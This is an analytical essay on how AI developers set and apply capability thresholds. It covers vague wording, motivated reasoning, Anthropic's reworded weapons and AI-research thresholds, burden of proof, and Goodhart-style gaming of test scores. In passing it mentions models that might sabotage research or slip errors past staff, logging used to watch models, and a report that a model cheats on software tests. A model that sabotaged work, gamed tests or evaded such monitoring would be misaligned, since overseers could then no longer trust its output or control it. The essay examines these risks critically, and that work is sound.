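That has stopped working in biology. Anthropic's account of its February 2026 policy says its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer use those tests to make a strong argument that the risk is low. Passing them isn't a strong argument that the risk is high either, since a model may know the answers without being able to help a novice complete the work. The company calls this a "zone of ambiguity". It supported an extensive laboratory trial to get better evidence,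 but says the results are still ambiguous, particularly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

The tests in the Opus 4 system card had numerical thresholds, but their results were mixed and together gave no verdict. On one set of virology questions, the previous generation of Claude had already exceeded the threshold, the experts' average score of 22.1%, so the test could no longer distinguish one model from the next. On two longer tasks, Anthropic would rule the danger out below 50% and rule it in above 80%. Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other. On a set of 33 questions about biological weapons, it beat the experts on 17, one fewer than its predecessor and far short of Anthropic's threshold of 27. Anthropic considered the human grading of that set unreliable.

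The laboratory trial has the timing problem that Anthropic describes. It ran from June to August 2025, two stronger models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, came out before it ended, and the results appeared in February 2026. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues reanalyzed the participants' conversations with the AI models. They found that the mid-2025 models had frequently given incorrect advice and that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. Many people had attributed the trial's result to tacit knowledge, the practical skill that comes from hands-on experience and that a chatbot can't easily teach. If wrong answers were also part of the reason, as the reanalysis suggests, better models will remove part of the obstacle, and a developer can't assume that the 2025 result holds for the models it sells at the end of 2026.

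## Do vague thresholds let developers judge in their own favour?

When test results are uncertain, someone has to decide how the threshold applies to the model, and that person usually works for the company that wants to sell it. Critics of vague thresholds rely on four premises: the wording allows more than one verdict on the same model, the company gains from the verdict that the model has not crossed the threshold, nobody outside the company can overrule its verdict, and people with room to choose tend to reach the answer they have reason to prefer. If all four are true, companies with vague thresholds will declare too few crossings, even when everyone involved is honest.

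### How differently people read the same word

In 1951 a group of senior American intelligence analysts agreed to write that a Soviet bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ran from 20% to 80%. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons similarly refers to weapons with "serious potential" for catastrophic damage.

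The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines "very likely" in its reports as a probability above 90% and "unlikely" as one below 33%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, gave 223 people 13 sentences from the 2007 report and asked what probability each sentence conveyed. The answers varied widely and were closer to 50% than the panel intended, even among readers who had the definitions in front of them. A later survey by Budescu and colleagues of more than 10,000 people in 24 countries found the same pattern. In both studies, people's interpretations of the words correlated with their existing opinions about climate change.

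These were ordinary readers giving quick answers, while a company's safety staff spend weeks on a determination and write detailed grading rubrics. But Kent's colleagues were professionals, and they disagreed about a sentence they had drafted themselves. The spread in interpretations matters only for models near the threshold, where the wording leaves developers free to choose either answer. No reasonable reading of "significantly help" would have applied to the chatbots of 2020.

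### How a stake changes the reading of the facts

The best evidence that people with a stake in a dispute read the same facts differently comes from bargaining experiments that the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein ran with colleagues and review in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997). The experiments used a real Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. The researchers randomly assigned participants to act as the plaintiff or the defendant, and gave both the same 27 pages of testimony, police reports and maps. Each pair then tried to agree on a settlement, with costs for delay. If they failed, the defendant had to pay the amount that a real judge had chosen after reading the same material.

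Before bargaining, each participant privately guessed the judge's award and earned a bonus if the guess was within $5,000 of it. Plaintiffs' guesses averaged about $14,500 higher than defendants'. Plaintiffs also gave higher estimates of what a neutral person would think fair, by about $17,700. Participants had nothing to gain by misreporting their private guesses, so they seem to have believed them.

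In a second experiment, some participants learned which side they were on only after reading the file. The two sides' guesses differed by about $7,000 in this group, against about $18,500 among those who had known their side from the start. Only 6% of the pairs who learned late failed to settle, against 28% of the others. Much of the bias therefore arose while people were reading, as they gave more weight to the evidence that helped them. Asking participants to list the weaknesses in their own case also reduced failures to settle, from 35% to 4%.

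The same review describes a field study of Pennsylvania's teachers' unions and school boards, which both cited "comparable" districts when arguing about pay. When the researchers asked each side to list those districts, the average salary was about $700 higher in the unions' list than in the boards'. The gap was around 2.4% of a salary, at a time when yearly raises averaged less than 5%. The two sides disagreed about the baseline, and AI developers likewise disagree about which baseline to use when measuring uplift.

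These results support the critics' last premise, but the measured bias was limited. A gap of $14,500 on a $100,000 scale can decide a close case but not reverse a clear one. The participants were also mostly students playing a role for small sums. A company's staff have far more at stake, which could strengthen the bias, but they also expect colleagues and outsiders to scrutinise their reasoning, which could weaken it.

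The order of events matters for AI companies too, because staff who test a model know from the first day which verdict their employer would prefer. A company can't hide that preference until they have seen the evidence, but it can copy the other remedy. Anthropic's policy asks people inside the company to look for weaknesses in each draft risk report. In February 2026 Anthropic promised that "separate internal reviewers" would do this, but its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company only to "solicit comprehensive internal feedback".

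### What a crossing costs the company

A company has a reason to misjudge whether it has crossed a threshold only if crossing it is expensive. The announcement of Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the original policy as a set of if-then commitments. People generally understood the safeguards required at the higher thresholds to include security strong enough to stop thieves working for a government.

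Holden Karnofsky helped to invent this kind of policy in 2023, joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewrite. By his account, Anthropic's leaders thought it reasonably likely that a model would cross the higher thresholds for weapons and for AI research within two years. He saw no way to build the required security in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be much the same. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have badly damaged the company, for what he considered little public benefit. He says he felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the dangerous abilities and that the safeguards were on schedule.

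He also says that he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. His evidence for the pressure is better than his evidence that it had no effect, since Babcock and Loewenstein's participants did not notice their own bias either. He has a personal stake, as an Anthropic employee married to the company's president, and his account supports dropping the expensive commitments, a change he had been urging since February 2025. Still, few people in his position volunteer that their company had a strong motive to misjudge danger.

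The rewrite reduced Anthropic's incentive to deny that a model has crossed a threshold, because it requires less of the company after a crossing. When a model reaches either of the chemical and biological thresholds, GovAI notes, Anthropic now promises to maintain at least its "ASL-3" protections, which are the filters, access controls and security measures it has applied since May 2025. Karnofsky argues that it is easier to be honest in a risk report when an unwelcome conclusion does not bring an unreasonable penalty. He is probably right, but a threshold also protects people less when the company has to do less after crossing it.

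Companies can also gain from judging a model too dangerous for general release, because that makes it sound impressive to investors and to customers in the security business. Missing a real danger would also severely damage a company's reputation, and perhaps its legal position. But these incentives are weaker than the incentive to avoid a pause of several years.

### Who can overrule the judgement

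Nobody outside Anthropic can reverse its determinations. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to demand an external review of a risk report, and it must approve the reviewers. The reviewers see a nearly complete report and publish their disagreements, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide. Until July, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to the unredacted report. Now Anthropic promises it to at least 200 employees and gives the others a version with minimal redactions, so fewer insiders can check the full reasoning.

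Karnofsky gives two reasons why the company required outside review only at a very high level of capability. A reviewer with access to secrets could criticise the company unfairly, and the company could not easily answer without revealing those secrets. The company also had almost no experience of such reviews, though it intends to seek them earlier than its policy requires. Publicity puts some pressure on a company, as METR's published disagreement about the AI research threshold shows, but critics can only try to persuade it.

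The same two officers who judge whether a model has crossed a threshold also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the trust. A company in this position can interpret a threshold generously or rewrite it, and it could rewrite a numerical threshold as easily as a vague one.

### The rewording of May 2026

Anthropic changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in February 2026 and again on 26 May. The March 2025 version covered models that could "substantially uplift" the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) changed this to models that could "significantly help threat actors", and the May text changed the criterion from help to substitution.

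| Element | February 2026 | Since 26 May 2026 | Easier to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model does | "Significantly help" | "Functionally substitute" for scarce world-leading experts | February |
| Which work | Creating or obtaining a weapon and deploying it | The whole path from designing an agent to deploying it | February |
| Who uses it | Threat actors, such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | A "well-resourced team", such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | About the same |
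| Size of the harm | "Far beyond" COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19, or worse | May |
| Baseline | None stated | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | May, as 2023 recedes |

Anthropic says only that it revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". The new text explains the change a little further by describing scarce expertise as "currently the primary barrier" to developing novel weapons.

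A decent argument for the change is that any strong biology model significantly helps trained biologists, just as a good laboratory or library does. A threshold that every capable model crosses does not separate the models that let a team do something it otherwise could not from the rest. If the lack of a few hundred specialists is all that stops a determined group from making a new pathogen, the model to worry about is one that can replace those specialists.

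Critics replied that this assumes what it needs to prove. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* points out that the new wording treats the lack of a world-leading specialist as the only obstacle that counts, and so ignores every other way a model could bring a weapon closer. It calls the new text "a strictly harder threshold to pass". Anthropic had called the change a clarification in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, but both this commentary and *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card* object that it was a revision, the word Anthropic uses in the policy itself.

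The critics are right about the word, but "strictly harder" goes too far. A model that could replace a specialist in making a weapon about as deadly as COVID-19 would cross the new threshold but not the old one, which required harm far beyond COVID-19. The new wording sets a higher bar for the kind of help and a lower one for the size of the harm, so it is harder to meet for a model that greatly helps experts without replacing them.

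### The verdict of June 2026

On 9 June, two weeks after the rewording, Anthropic published its assessment of such a model in a *System Card* (2026). The model was released in two forms. Claude Mythos 5, without the filters for high-risk subjects, was available only to selected partners, while Claude Fable 5, with those filters, went on general sale. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons but was close to it, and called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" and could materially raise expert teams' chances of developing a novel biological weapon.

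The strongest evidence for a crossing came from an exercise with a peaceful task. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using AI models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from an engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat all three teams with one. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

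Teams without a specialist took the top two places, and Anthropic saw this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. This is weak evidence, because with only six teams the same result would happen by chance one time in five.

Other evidence suggested that the model had not crossed the threshold. It was good at recombining published knowledge, but it rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new. It also tended to carry out plans even after identifying flaws in them. In a separate trial, five teams of three used it to plan a catastrophic biological attack, and every plan had a critical gap.

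The February wording would almost certainly have given a different verdict on the kind of help involved. The old threshold covered models that could "significantly help threat actors", and Anthropic's own finding repeats that phrase with "uplift" in place of "help". It is less clear whether Mythos 5 met the rest of the old threshold. The February text mentioned "moderately resourced" teams, though only as an example, while the finding concerns well-resourced ones. The February text also required potential damage far beyond COVID-19, and Anthropic did not say whether the weapons that Mythos 5 could help with would be that destructive. A careful reader applying the February wording could have found that the model crossed the threshold, and would have had trouble ruling that out. Anthropic's verdict is defensible under the May wording.

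None of this proves that the company reworded the threshold to get that verdict. It was probably already testing Mythos 5 in late May, so its staff may have known how the new wording would affect the result. But people who sincerely believe a rule is badly drafted are most likely to notice the problem when the rule is about to apply to them. Outsiders can't distinguish a sincere change from a calculated one, and the bargaining experiments suggest that insiders might struggle to as well.

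The verdict affected safeguards less than one might expect. Anthropic said that a model may now be able to replace world-class experts "in a few areas", and it gave Fable 5 new filters that block advanced biology research and pass such requests to a weaker model. If a model crosses the threshold, the policy requires similar protections, which must be at least as strong as ASL-3 and cover a wider set of uses. It also requires the company to identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and send recommendations to policymakers.

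Declaring the threshold crossed would mainly have changed what Anthropic had to admit. In its risk reports, Anthropic must discuss whether it meets the more demanding industry-wide standard for each threshold it has crossed, and for novel weapons that standard also covers attackers who steal the model. In the same system card, Anthropic conceded that a determined and well-funded state could have "a significant chance" of obtaining the model's biological abilities without safeguards. It thought states were not currently prioritising such attempts and judged the overall risk low.

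### When companies decided against themselves

Vague thresholds do not always lead developers to judge in their own favour, since companies have several times applied burdensome safeguards to their own models. Anthropic did so in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, despite a trial result in its acceptable range. According to Karnofsky, the ASL-3 protections required work from teams across the company, irritated customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, and left staff to decide who deserved an exemption.

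OpenAI has acted in a similar way on cybersecurity. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" in that field, as a precaution. On 7 August, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, the company said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra would reach "Critical", the top level in its framework. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it named Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity.

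These cases show that a developer can read a vague threshold against its own interest, though the consequences were manageable each time. Anthropic could still sell Opus 4 with filters, and OpenAI began to release Astra two days after calling it Critical, in a version that refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks. Neither company has yet declared that a model crossed a threshold that required withholding it altogether, so these cases don't show how a company would judge when a crossing meant a long halt, the situation that worried Karnofsky.

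### How the burden of proof decided these cases

The evidence on both Opus 4 and Mythos 5 proved neither safety nor danger, but Anthropic reached opposite verdicts because it treated a different answer as the default in each case. Under the policy in force in May 2025, it had to make an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far" from a threshold. It could not do so for Opus 4, so it applied the safeguards. This precaution did not require settling what "significantly" meant. Karnofsky writes that nine months later, after a large laboratory trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A rule requiring proof that the threshold had been crossed would therefore still not have triggered the safeguards.

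The 2026 policy no longer tests whether a model is sufficiently far from a threshold. It calls for Anthropic to discuss in its risk reports whether it believes it has crossed one. Anthropic itself places Mythos 5 near the border, which can hardly count as sufficiently far, so the model would have failed the earlier test even under the new, harder wording.

Anthropic used both defaults in the June system card. For known weapons, it said Mythos 5's strong results would lead it to treat the model as over the threshold unless there was compelling evidence to the contrary. For novel weapons, it looked for evidence that the model had crossed the threshold, and listed the shortcomings it considered "most disqualifying". It also said it could not test in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work, and counted this as a further limitation. If Anthropic had needed to rule out a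 crossing, the lack of laboratory tests would have counted against release.

OpenAI's announcement of 7 August worked like the 2025 policy. The company tightened its controls more than three weeks before it said whether Astra had crossed the threshold. A rule that required a positive finding first would have left the model under the older controls during that time.

A heavier burden of proof does not remove self-serving judgement, but it makes the resulting mistakes less serious. Suppose wishful thinking lowers every staff estimate of the chance that a model has crossed the threshold by 15 percentage points. If the company applies safeguards only when a crossing is more likely than not, it wrongly exempts models with an honest estimate between 50% and 65%. If it applies them unless it is at least 90% sure that there was no crossing, it wrongly exempts models with an honest estimate between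 10% and 25%. A model wrongly exempted under the second rule is therefore much less likely to be dangerous.

If developers have to show that their models are safe, they will put safeguards on some harmless ones, and Karnofsky himself is unsure whether Anthropic's filters against weapons misuse were worth the effort. The requirement is also qualitative, so a company can persuade itself that it has ruled out a danger, especially when the evidence is as subjective as Anthropic's was for Claude Opus 4.6. Even so, the requirement makes a company publish an argument that outsiders can criticise, when it could otherwise simply report that it had found no proof of danger.

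Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1, its next model of this class, also fell short of the threshold for novel weapons. It kept the lighter burden and released the public version with the same biological safeguards as before.

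## What happened when developers put a number on AI speeding up AI research?

Anthropic's threshold for AI research can show how the company judges itself against a number, because it has included one in some form since October 2024, while the company's weapons thresholds contain no figure that decides a case. The AI research threshold addresses the fear that AI systems capable of such research would speed up the development of their successors, and that dangerous abilities would then arrive faster than companies could build safeguards. Anthropic has rewritten it four times, and in November 2026 the company declared that it had met the threshold.

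### A number built from three estimates

Under Anthropic's October 2024 policy, a model would cross the threshold if it could either fully automate the work of an "entry-level remote-only Researcher" at the company or cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling is growth in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra training computation. Anthropic defined dramatic acceleration as a year in which the effective compute of the world's most capable model grew as much as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. It estimated average growth at 35-fold a year, so two years' growth was 35 × 35, which it gave as about 1,000-fold.

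Anthropic got the figure of 35 by multiplying three estimates. It assumed that the computation used to train leading models had grown 4.2-fold a year, that better algorithms added another 2.8-fold, and that improvements made after the main training run added another 3-fold. The first two figures came from published research, and Anthropic called the third an "informal estimate". Squaring the product magnifies any error in it. If improvements after training were worth 2-fold, the threshold would be about 550-fold growth in a year, and if they were worth 4-fold, it would be about 2,200-fold. Rounding also matters a little, since 35 squared is 1,225, and growth of 1,000-fold is 1.94 times the average pace rather than twice it.

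The formula also did not account for the cause of the growth. Anthropic or another company could have produced a 1,000-fold increase largely by spending far more on chips, with no help from AI.

In March 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) split the two routes into separate thresholds and kept the figures. A model that could dramatically accelerate AI research now required at least enough security to stop thieves working for a state, while one that could replace a junior researcher required less. Under both versions, Anthropic would treat both AI research thresholds as out of reach as long as a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, so it did not have to work out any rate of acceleration until its models could do those tasks.

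### What it means to double progress

Version 3.0 dropped the junior researcher, the shortcut and the 35-fold estimate in February 2026. Anthropic would now consider the threshold crossed once a model "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". The new version kept the ratio and the years but replaced effective compute with "AI progress", and it did not specify how to measure AI progress. Some readers took this wording to be about researchers' productivity.

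Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (April 2026) uses a worked example to define what doubling the rate of AI progress means. In the example, training compute grows 3-fold in a normal year and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, for a 9-fold effective scale-up. Two normal years give a scale-up of 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate of progress means achieving an 81-fold scale-up in one year.

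Effective compute grows by a multiple each year, so doubling the pace squares the yearly factor. If a normal year multiplies effective compute by g, a pace r times as fast multiplies it by gʳ. The pace r is therefore the logarithm of the observed yearly scale-up divided by the logarithm of g. An 18-fold increase in a year is only about 1.3 times the normal pace, so reading "double" as 18-fold would set the threshold far too low.

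In the same example, doubling researchers' output would not double overall progress. If researchers made two years of algorithmic progress in one while compute grew as usual, the scale-up would be 9 × 3 = 27, which is 1.5 times the normal pace. To reach 81 with the usual growth in compute, they would have to improve algorithms 27-fold in one year, which normally takes three. Their productivity might have to rise more than threefold, because experiments also need compute.

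Version 3.1 also replaced the 2018–2024 baseline with the rate that Anthropic would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions" to research. The doubling now had to be plausibly due in substantial part to automated research or engineering, rather than more staff or computing power, so that the trend "could lead to even greater acceleration". Even without measured acceleration, the company could cross the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. That is a much higher bar than the 2024 standard of replacing a single junior researcher.

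These changes fixed the main defect of the original formula, which would have counted a surge in spending as crossing the threshold. But nobody can observe how fast research would now be moving without AI, whereas the pace of 2018–2024 can be estimated, if only roughly, from the historical record.

On 8 July 2026, version 3.4 added a comparison, so that progress now has to be double the rate expected without AI and also double the fastest rate Anthropic has observed over at least three model generations without significant AI contributions. The company also changed "could lead" to "seems likely to lead" in the wording about "even greater acceleration."

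### Three cases under three wordings

The table applies these wordings to three invented companies. For each, the normal pace from 2018 to 2024 was a 9-fold scale-up every year.

| Case | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Version 3.1 (April 2026) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes researchers twice as productive, but a shortage of chips for experiments keeps progress at 9-fold | Crossed if "progress" means productivity, not crossed if it means better models | Not crossed: progress is no faster than it would be without AI | Not crossed, for the same reason |
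| The company buys far more computing power, and progress doubles to 81-fold | Probably not crossed: the extra chips sped up progress, and the model did not | Not crossed: AI did not cause the doubling | Not crossed, for the same reason |
| Progress would have slowed to 3-fold, but AI keeps it at 9-fold | Unclear: progress is no faster than in 2018–2024, but the same model might have doubled the pace in those years | Probably crossed: 9-fold is double the pace of 3-fold, though the trend might not accelerate further | Not crossed: 9-fold is no faster than the earlier pace |

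April's rewording settled the case of the chip shortage, and July's settled the case of the company whose progress would otherwise have slowed. The company with the extra chips gets the same verdict under every version, but only because its example in the table assumes that AI played no part. At a real company whose staff use AI every day, someone would have to work out how much of the doubling came from the chips.

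Anthropic revised the threshold in July because people had asked about a case like the last one in the table. It explained in its change log that if other factors kept slowing research down while AI sped it up, there could be a strong argument that the trend would continue without accelerating. The threshold is meant to catch the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which each generation of AI speeds up the next, rather than a steady pace of progress.

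This is a reasonable account of what the threshold is for, but it leaves out part of the danger. A company whose research would run at half its pace without AI depends heavily on its models, which gives them many opportunities to sabotage the work or slip errors past staff. Anthropic covers some of this with its separate threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. The slowdown could also end. If it came from a shortage of chips, progress would jump when the shortage ended, and the company would only then find itself over the threshold.

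The July wording is strictly harder to meet than April's on the acceleration route, because any company that doubles both rates has also doubled the expected one, and any trend that seems likely to accelerate also could. The May rewording of the weapons threshold did not make that threshold strictly harder to meet. The July change took effect a week before the date on which METR later assessed the company's pace, which again raises concern about rules changing just before they apply.

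### Judging the pace

Anthropic's February 2026 determination on Claude Opus 4.6 addressed whether the model could fully automate a junior researcher's work, not how much it could speed up research. Anthropic found that it could not, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the junior researcher threshold from its policy and added one about sabotage that served much of the same purpose.

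Anthropic first tested for the doubling in its August risk report. According to Zinner, it wrote that leading indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". METR calculated from the unredacted report that Anthropic's own figures implied a factor of 1.97, and thought the public version understated the acceleration.

Readers of the public version could not tell whether the factor was closer to 1.97 or 1.2, since both are less than 2. In the policy's example, 1.97 corresponds to a 76-fold scale-up in a year and the threshold to an 81-fold one. Nobody can measure AI progress finely enough to distinguish the two. The same measurement would have counted as a crossing under the 2024 formula, which rounded its threshold down to 1,000-fold, because a pace of 1.97 times the average would have produced about 1,100-fold growth.

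METR found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but reported that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not.

The next judgements came from documents for Anthropic's stock-market listing. In its first prospectus, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November the company added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report, notes that the company had not yet found that any current model exceeded the threshold.

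Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. In the system card, the company said it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to replacing the research staff. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic filed another amendment the next day, which set the price range for its shares. In that amendment, the company announced that it had met the threshold on the basis of "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It also removed the statement that no current model exceeded the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

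The system card and the filing are consistent. The policy counts a doubling that Anthropic will "observe or expect", and the rate of progress is for the company's whole line of models, so Anthropic can expect its pace to double even if no existing model has doubled it. The original 2024 threshold also covered growth that Anthropic "observed or projected". The February 2026 wording dropped expected growth, and the April wording restored it.

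There is a good case for counting expectations, because most evidence of acceleration consists, in the filing's words, of "lagging indicators". By the time test scores show that models are improving faster, the company has finished the research behind those models and moved on to the next ones. A company that waits for the scores therefore applies its safeguards a generation late. Anthropic has admitted that it missed an acceleration before.

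But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. METR could recalculate a factor from Anthropic's data on past models. The filing does not specify which future models Anthropic has in mind for the November determination, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR says Anthropic's redactions prevented it from discussing some material, including forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid giving other developers information that could speed them up.

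### What crossing the threshold changed

The determination left the consequences partly unclear, because several of Anthropic's promises apply to a particular model, and the company did not name one. For example, outside review is compulsory only for reports that cover a model over the threshold, and Anthropic had written the day before that its newest released model was not over it. A literal reader could therefore argue that the threshold has been met without making outside review compulsory. The promise to delay development when Anthropic has a clear lead is broader, since it also covers a model over the threshold that the company "will imminently develop". Anthropic said in the filing that it was still "evaluating the implications".

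Some of the safeguards for this threshold do not require the company to name a model or to slow down. The company promises ambitious security research and what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it logs all critical AI development work and uses AI to search the logs for threats from staff or from the models themselves. It also plans to test systematically whether its models have harmful tendencies.

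On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced two measures that delay its AI development. The company will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, although Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days in the same post. It has also postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He described the postponement as proactive rather than a response to any incident. The report does not link either measure to the determination, and neither is on the policy's list of safeguards for the threshold.

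The waiting period is also a number, but it is much easier to apply than the doubling. Anthropic's staff can check company records to see whether a model began work on its successor on day 10 or day 15. They do not have to estimate how fast research would have gone without AI. But the number of days does not measure how much danger the company is in, so it cannot replace a threshold meant to detect danger.

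### What the number settled, and what it left open

Since April 2026, Anthropic and its critics have shared a definition of "dramatic acceleration" based on a doubling. METR could therefore object that 1.97 was close to the threshold, which it could not have done precisely if the policy had said only "dramatic". The definition also makes revisions easier to judge. Anthropic publishes a change log for all its thresholds, but readers can show that July's wording is stricter than April's because both versions set out separate conditions with a stated ratio.

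The ratio of two is the only part of the threshold that has stayed the same through every rewording. The baseline has changed from a historical average to an estimate of what would happen without AI, and then to that estimate combined with a past record. The choice of baseline matters more than a small error in measuring progress. Suppose that a company's progress was 9-fold a year until 2024, rose to 27-fold for three model generations, and is now 200-fold. The company is progressing 2.4 times as fast as the 9-fold rate, which crosses the threshold, but only 1.6 times as fast as the 27-fold rate, which does not.

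Under the July wording, the threshold depends on whether AI contributed significantly to the 27-fold period. If it did not, that period becomes the baseline and the threshold rises to 729-fold. A company that gives AI little credit for its past speed-ups therefore sets itself a higher threshold. Anthropic considered a similar question in its August report. It was fairly confident that its 2025 speed-up came from factors other than AI, but it considered its models a key factor in the faster trends that continued into 2026.

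The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework treats AI research ability as "Critical" if it produces a model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, a baseline that OpenAI's later judgements cannot change. That fivefold speed-up is much larger than Anthropic's doubling. A generation that took a year in 2024 would take about ten weeks, compared with six months at double the pace. In Anthropic's example, a fivefold pace would mean a scale-up of 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold, in a year. OpenAI still has to decide which two models are a generation apart. The figure may also change, because the company reportedly plans to rewrite its safety rules.

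The number also doesn't establish that AI caused the doubling. An uplift trial can compare people who have AI with people who don't, but Anthropic can't compare itself with a version of the company that does the same research without AI. It has to estimate both the rate of progress it would expect without AI and AI's share of the doubling. The word "plausible" makes the second estimate less demanding, since a substantial contribution from AI will nearly always be plausible at a company that uses it throughout its research. The first is more demanding and leaves more room for judgement.

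Anthropic's policy also does not name a test or index for measuring progress in "aggregate capabilities". The 81-fold example is about effective compute, and the company describes it as "something like" what a doubling would involve. Two analysts who agreed on the ratio, the baseline and the cause could still get different answers if one used test scores and the other used effective compute. In its July change log, Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". UA.News reports that the company is considering another policy update to keep the development of its most advanced models under human control.

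## Do exact thresholds get gamed?

An exact threshold stated as a test score or an amount of training compute leaves a developer less to argue about than one stated as a doubling of AI progress, but it also gives the developer a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People now use "Goodhart's law" to mean that a measure becomes unreliable once people try to change it. A test score may track danger quite well while developers only record it. Once the score decides whether a model can go on sale, the developer has a reason to change it, and the easiest ways of doing so may leave the model just as dangerous.

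### Four ways a measure comes apart from its object

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) imagine a regulator who cares about a goal but can observe only a proxy for it, and who permits whatever meets a cutoff on that proxy. They describe four mechanisms by which the proxy and the goal diverge, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

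The regressional effect occurs because picking the best result on an imperfect measure also selects for lucky errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems with AI agents, gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is seldom the best. In a safety test, the errors come from the set-up, such as the wording of the prompts, the number of attempts and how graders mark the answers.

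Suppose a rule bars the release of any model that lies in 50% or more of its answers on a test. One model lies in 52% of its answers, averaged over all the reasonable ways of running the test, and results from individual set-ups are normally distributed around that average with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. A developer that runs one set-up has a 31% chance of getting a score below 50%, but this rises to 84% if it runs five independent set-ups and reports the lowest score. The lowest of five scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations, or 4.7 points, below the mean, so the developer reports about 47% for the same model. The shift is smaller if the set-ups share some of their errors. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, it is 0.82 standard deviations, or 3.3 points.

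This can happen without anyone cheating. A team gets much the same benefit if it looks for bugs in its test only until the score is low enough. A statistician could correct for the selection, which is why *Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest of the four effects to beat. But the correction depends on how many set-ups the developer tried, and only the developer knows that. If the rule instead counted the highest score from all the runs, the developer would do best to run the test only once.

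The size of the problem also depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure as the true quantity plus an error. If the errors are normally distributed, Goodhart's law is weak, and a better score still tends to mean a somewhat better result. If very large errors are common enough compared with real differences in quality, the best scores come mostly from errors, and a higher score among them can mean a worse result. A test with a bug that occasionally produces a very wrong score is therefore more dangerous to rely on than one that is slightly off every time.

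A measure can also work over its ordinary range and fail at the extremes, which is called the extremal effect. A wind gauge, for example, may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. METR's time horizon has a similar limit. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite are designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. A 40-hour threshold would be as exact as a four-hour one, but there would be very little evidence to show which side of it a model was on.

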